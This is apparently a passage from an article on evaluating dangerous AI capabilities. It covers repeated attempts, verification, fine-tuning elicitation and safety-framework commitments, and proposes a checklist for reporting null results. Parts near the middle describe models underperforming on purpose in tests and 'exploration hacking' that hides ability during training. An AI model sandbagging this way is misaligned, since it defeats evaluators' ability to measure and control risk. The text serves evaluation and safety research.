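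Better elicitation finds the ability in fewer attempts because it makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If a better setup or some training raises the success rate from 0.5% to 5%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is only 0.6%.

The rule for counting successes also matters. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, so that lucky successes don't count. This is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a task that a model solves 0.5% of the time would pass that test in only about one of every 4,000 sets of five attempts. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a single success deserves attention if the transcript shows that it was real.

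### When repeated attempts help a real actor

A thousand attempts at a success rate of 0.5% produce about five correct results and 995 wrong ones. The correct results are useful only to an actor who can identify them. If an attempt either opens a system or doesn't, the actor knows at once whether it worked. An actor with no way to check has to pick a result at random, which has only a 0.5% chance of being correct.

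A partial check helps more than no check but less than a perfect one. Suppose five of 1,000 results are correct, and a check accepts all five and 5% of the wrong ones. About 50 wrong results also pass, so a random pick from the accepted results is right about 9% of the time, 18 times the 0.5% rate without a check.

McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. This raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 points when they told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Their main scores count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A score based on the best of many answers is therefore achievable in practice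 only if somebody can recognise the best one.

Checking can also be possible but slow. If each check takes a week of laboratory work, 1,000 checks take about 19 years. Failures may also attract attention. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the actor caught, the actor has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding before being caught, even with unlimited attempts.

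On a task with several stages, being able to check each stage greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If each of three stages succeeds 0.5% of the time, an actor who can check and save progress after each stage needs about 600 tries on average. An actor who learns only at the end whether everything worked needs about 8 million.

AISI reports that extra compute seems to help most in areas such as code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where agents can check their own work, and may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. A rare success is therefore more worrying in a cybersecurity test than in one where only a slow experiment can confirm the answer. Before applying the 1,000-attempt arithmetic, an evaluator should state whether the agent could check its own work on the task.

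### How developers elicit, and what they promise

Developers mostly elicit capabilities in two ways. They give instructions, tools and large budgets to a version of the model that has little or no training to refuse requests, or they train the model further on tasks like the one in question. Further training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

In the 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. This kind of comparison can be used even if the model succeeds at some tasks, but its conclusion depends on how close the training came to what a determined outsider could achieve and on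 whether the earlier judgement about o3 was right.

Companies say in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they manage catastrophic risks, how far they will go. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion asks whether the company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors:

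| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

Even Anthropic and Microsoft, which acknowledge the need to match realistic attackers, don't specify in their frameworks how many people, attempts or dollars they assume an attacker has. Most companies also say little about improvements that arrive after the test, but Microsoft commits to testing again at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

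These scores describe written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Anthropic also released a new version of its framework while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study.

Evaluators who match an attacker's budget may still miss dangerous capabilities if the attacker has better data. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, counts fine-tuning as evidence of adequate elicitation, but notes that a state may have high-quality private data that the evaluators lack. That data may include correct solutions that the evaluators could not supply in the demonstration test, and the state's copy of the model might learn from them.

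### When elicitation bounds risk

An evaluator needs an upper limit on what a model will do after release, but a test directly provides only a lower limit on what it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how to get from the lower limit to the upper one. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer test task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and uses the result to work out how much harm the model could do.

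People may get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Redwood Research suggests using a test team as a stand-in for those people and checking whether it is at least as capable as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than any lone terrorist. It can't stand in for everyone who will ever work on an open-weight model, because methods keep improving after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test every few months and respond if the result gets worse. Once the weights are public, it can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

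The other risk is that the model itself performs worse in the test than it will after release. It may have learned to avoid tasks that look harmful, for example, or to imitate what a typical person would do instead of looking for the best approach. To argue that training removes such habits, Redwood Research says, a developer has to show two things:

- The habit appears during the elicitation training as well as in the final test. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the model might hold back on only one of the test tasks, and the training would never correct it.
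- The training signal penalises the habit strongly enough to remove it. This can fail if the human examples are worse than what the model could do in its own way. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might have lowered their performance.

The second point agrees with the results from *POPE* and from Zhai and colleagues' search agents, where imitation alone underestimated what a model could learn. An evaluator who relies on demonstrations should also try reinforcement learning if the model succeeds often enough to learn from it.

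A developer can also test the elicitation method itself by training a model to hide a known ability and asking evaluators to recover it. If they recover only half of the original performance, a null result from the same method is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. However, a model with an artificial weakness may behave differently from one that underperforms for natural reasons. The test also can't show whether the method would find abilities that nobody has yet seen in any model.

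A model might also deliberately explore too little during training, as *Exploration Hacking* discusses. A plateau would then be misleading evidence of what the model can do.

### When elicitation teaches the skill

Strong elicitation, by contrast, may create the ability it is supposed to measure. The agent facing the 20-press lock opens it every time after one demonstration, but only because the demonstration contained the answer. An evaluator would be wrong to report that the agent had always been able to open locks.

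Redwood Research recognises that a model trained directly on a dangerous task may learn the task from the training. The developer can reduce this risk by making the training tasks overlap less with the test tasks, but then the training may no longer correct a habit that appears only on the test tasks, and no choice of tasks removes both problems completely.

Whether a newly taught skill should count depends on who could teach it. Suppose a model solves these shares of a set of dangerous tasks:

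| Elicitation | Share solved | Whose ability this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with a simple prompt | 5% | A casual user |
| Good tools and a large budget | 20% | A skilled user without access to the weights |
| Training on harmless tasks of a similar kind | 30% | Someone who can train the model but has no dangerous data |
| Training on solutions to similar dangerous tasks | 60% | Someone who can train the model and already has expert solutions |

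The 60% would overstate the present risk from a closed model that outsiders can't train. For an open-weight model, it may be a fair estimate of what a well-equipped group could achieve. But a group that already has expert solutions to similar tasks may need the model less than others do, so the extra harm could be smaller than you would expect from the score.

The sampling and format controls described earlier help distinguish a hidden ability from a new one. A few successes by the original model, or a similar gain from training on harmless tasks in the same format, suggest that the elicitation did not supply much dangerous knowledge. The number of training examples is also evidence, because a few examples can stop a model from refusing or teach it to use a tool, but usually can't teach it a whole field. They can still supply a single missing fact, as with the lock, so the test tasks should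 require different facts from the training examples.

It is still better to measure all four levels and report them separately. An evaluator who stops at the simple prompt gets 5% and can't tell whether the next level would have given 6% or 60%.

### What to report beside a null result

A bare statement that the model failed leaves the reader unable to tell a weak model from a weak test. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for published evaluations, which covers details such as the exact model version, the test date and the reasoning setting. For a null result on a dangerous capability, an evaluator should report at least the following:

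1. The number of attempts at each task, and the highest success rate that is still plausible. With 20 failures at each of 40 tasks, the average success rate is probably below 0.4%, but the rate on any single task could still be as high as 14%.
2. The score at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", based on whether more compute still lets the model solve new tasks.
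3. The setup, including the tools, the turn limit, the sampling settings and how the model kept track of earlier steps.
4. How attempts counted as successes, and whether the model or the evaluator could recognise a correct answer.
5. Why the attempts failed. If 40% ran out of tokens and 20% ended in refusals, most of the failures say little about ability.
6. What training the evaluators tried, how it went, and whether the same method recovered a known ability in another model. If they used reinforcement learning, they should also give the number of successful rollouts and the share of all-fail groups.
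7. Whom the test was meant to represent, with an estimate of that person's or group's money, skill, data and number of attempts.
8. When the result expires. A new tool, a better fine-tuning method or a public release of the weights should each prompt another test.

Some of these details could help an attacker, so the evaluator may have to leave them out of the public version. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends documenting the elicitation and giving independent reviewers the report and transcripts of individual runs. The reviewers can look for signs of capability that the public score doesn't show, such as an agent that completed most of a task before its budget ran out.
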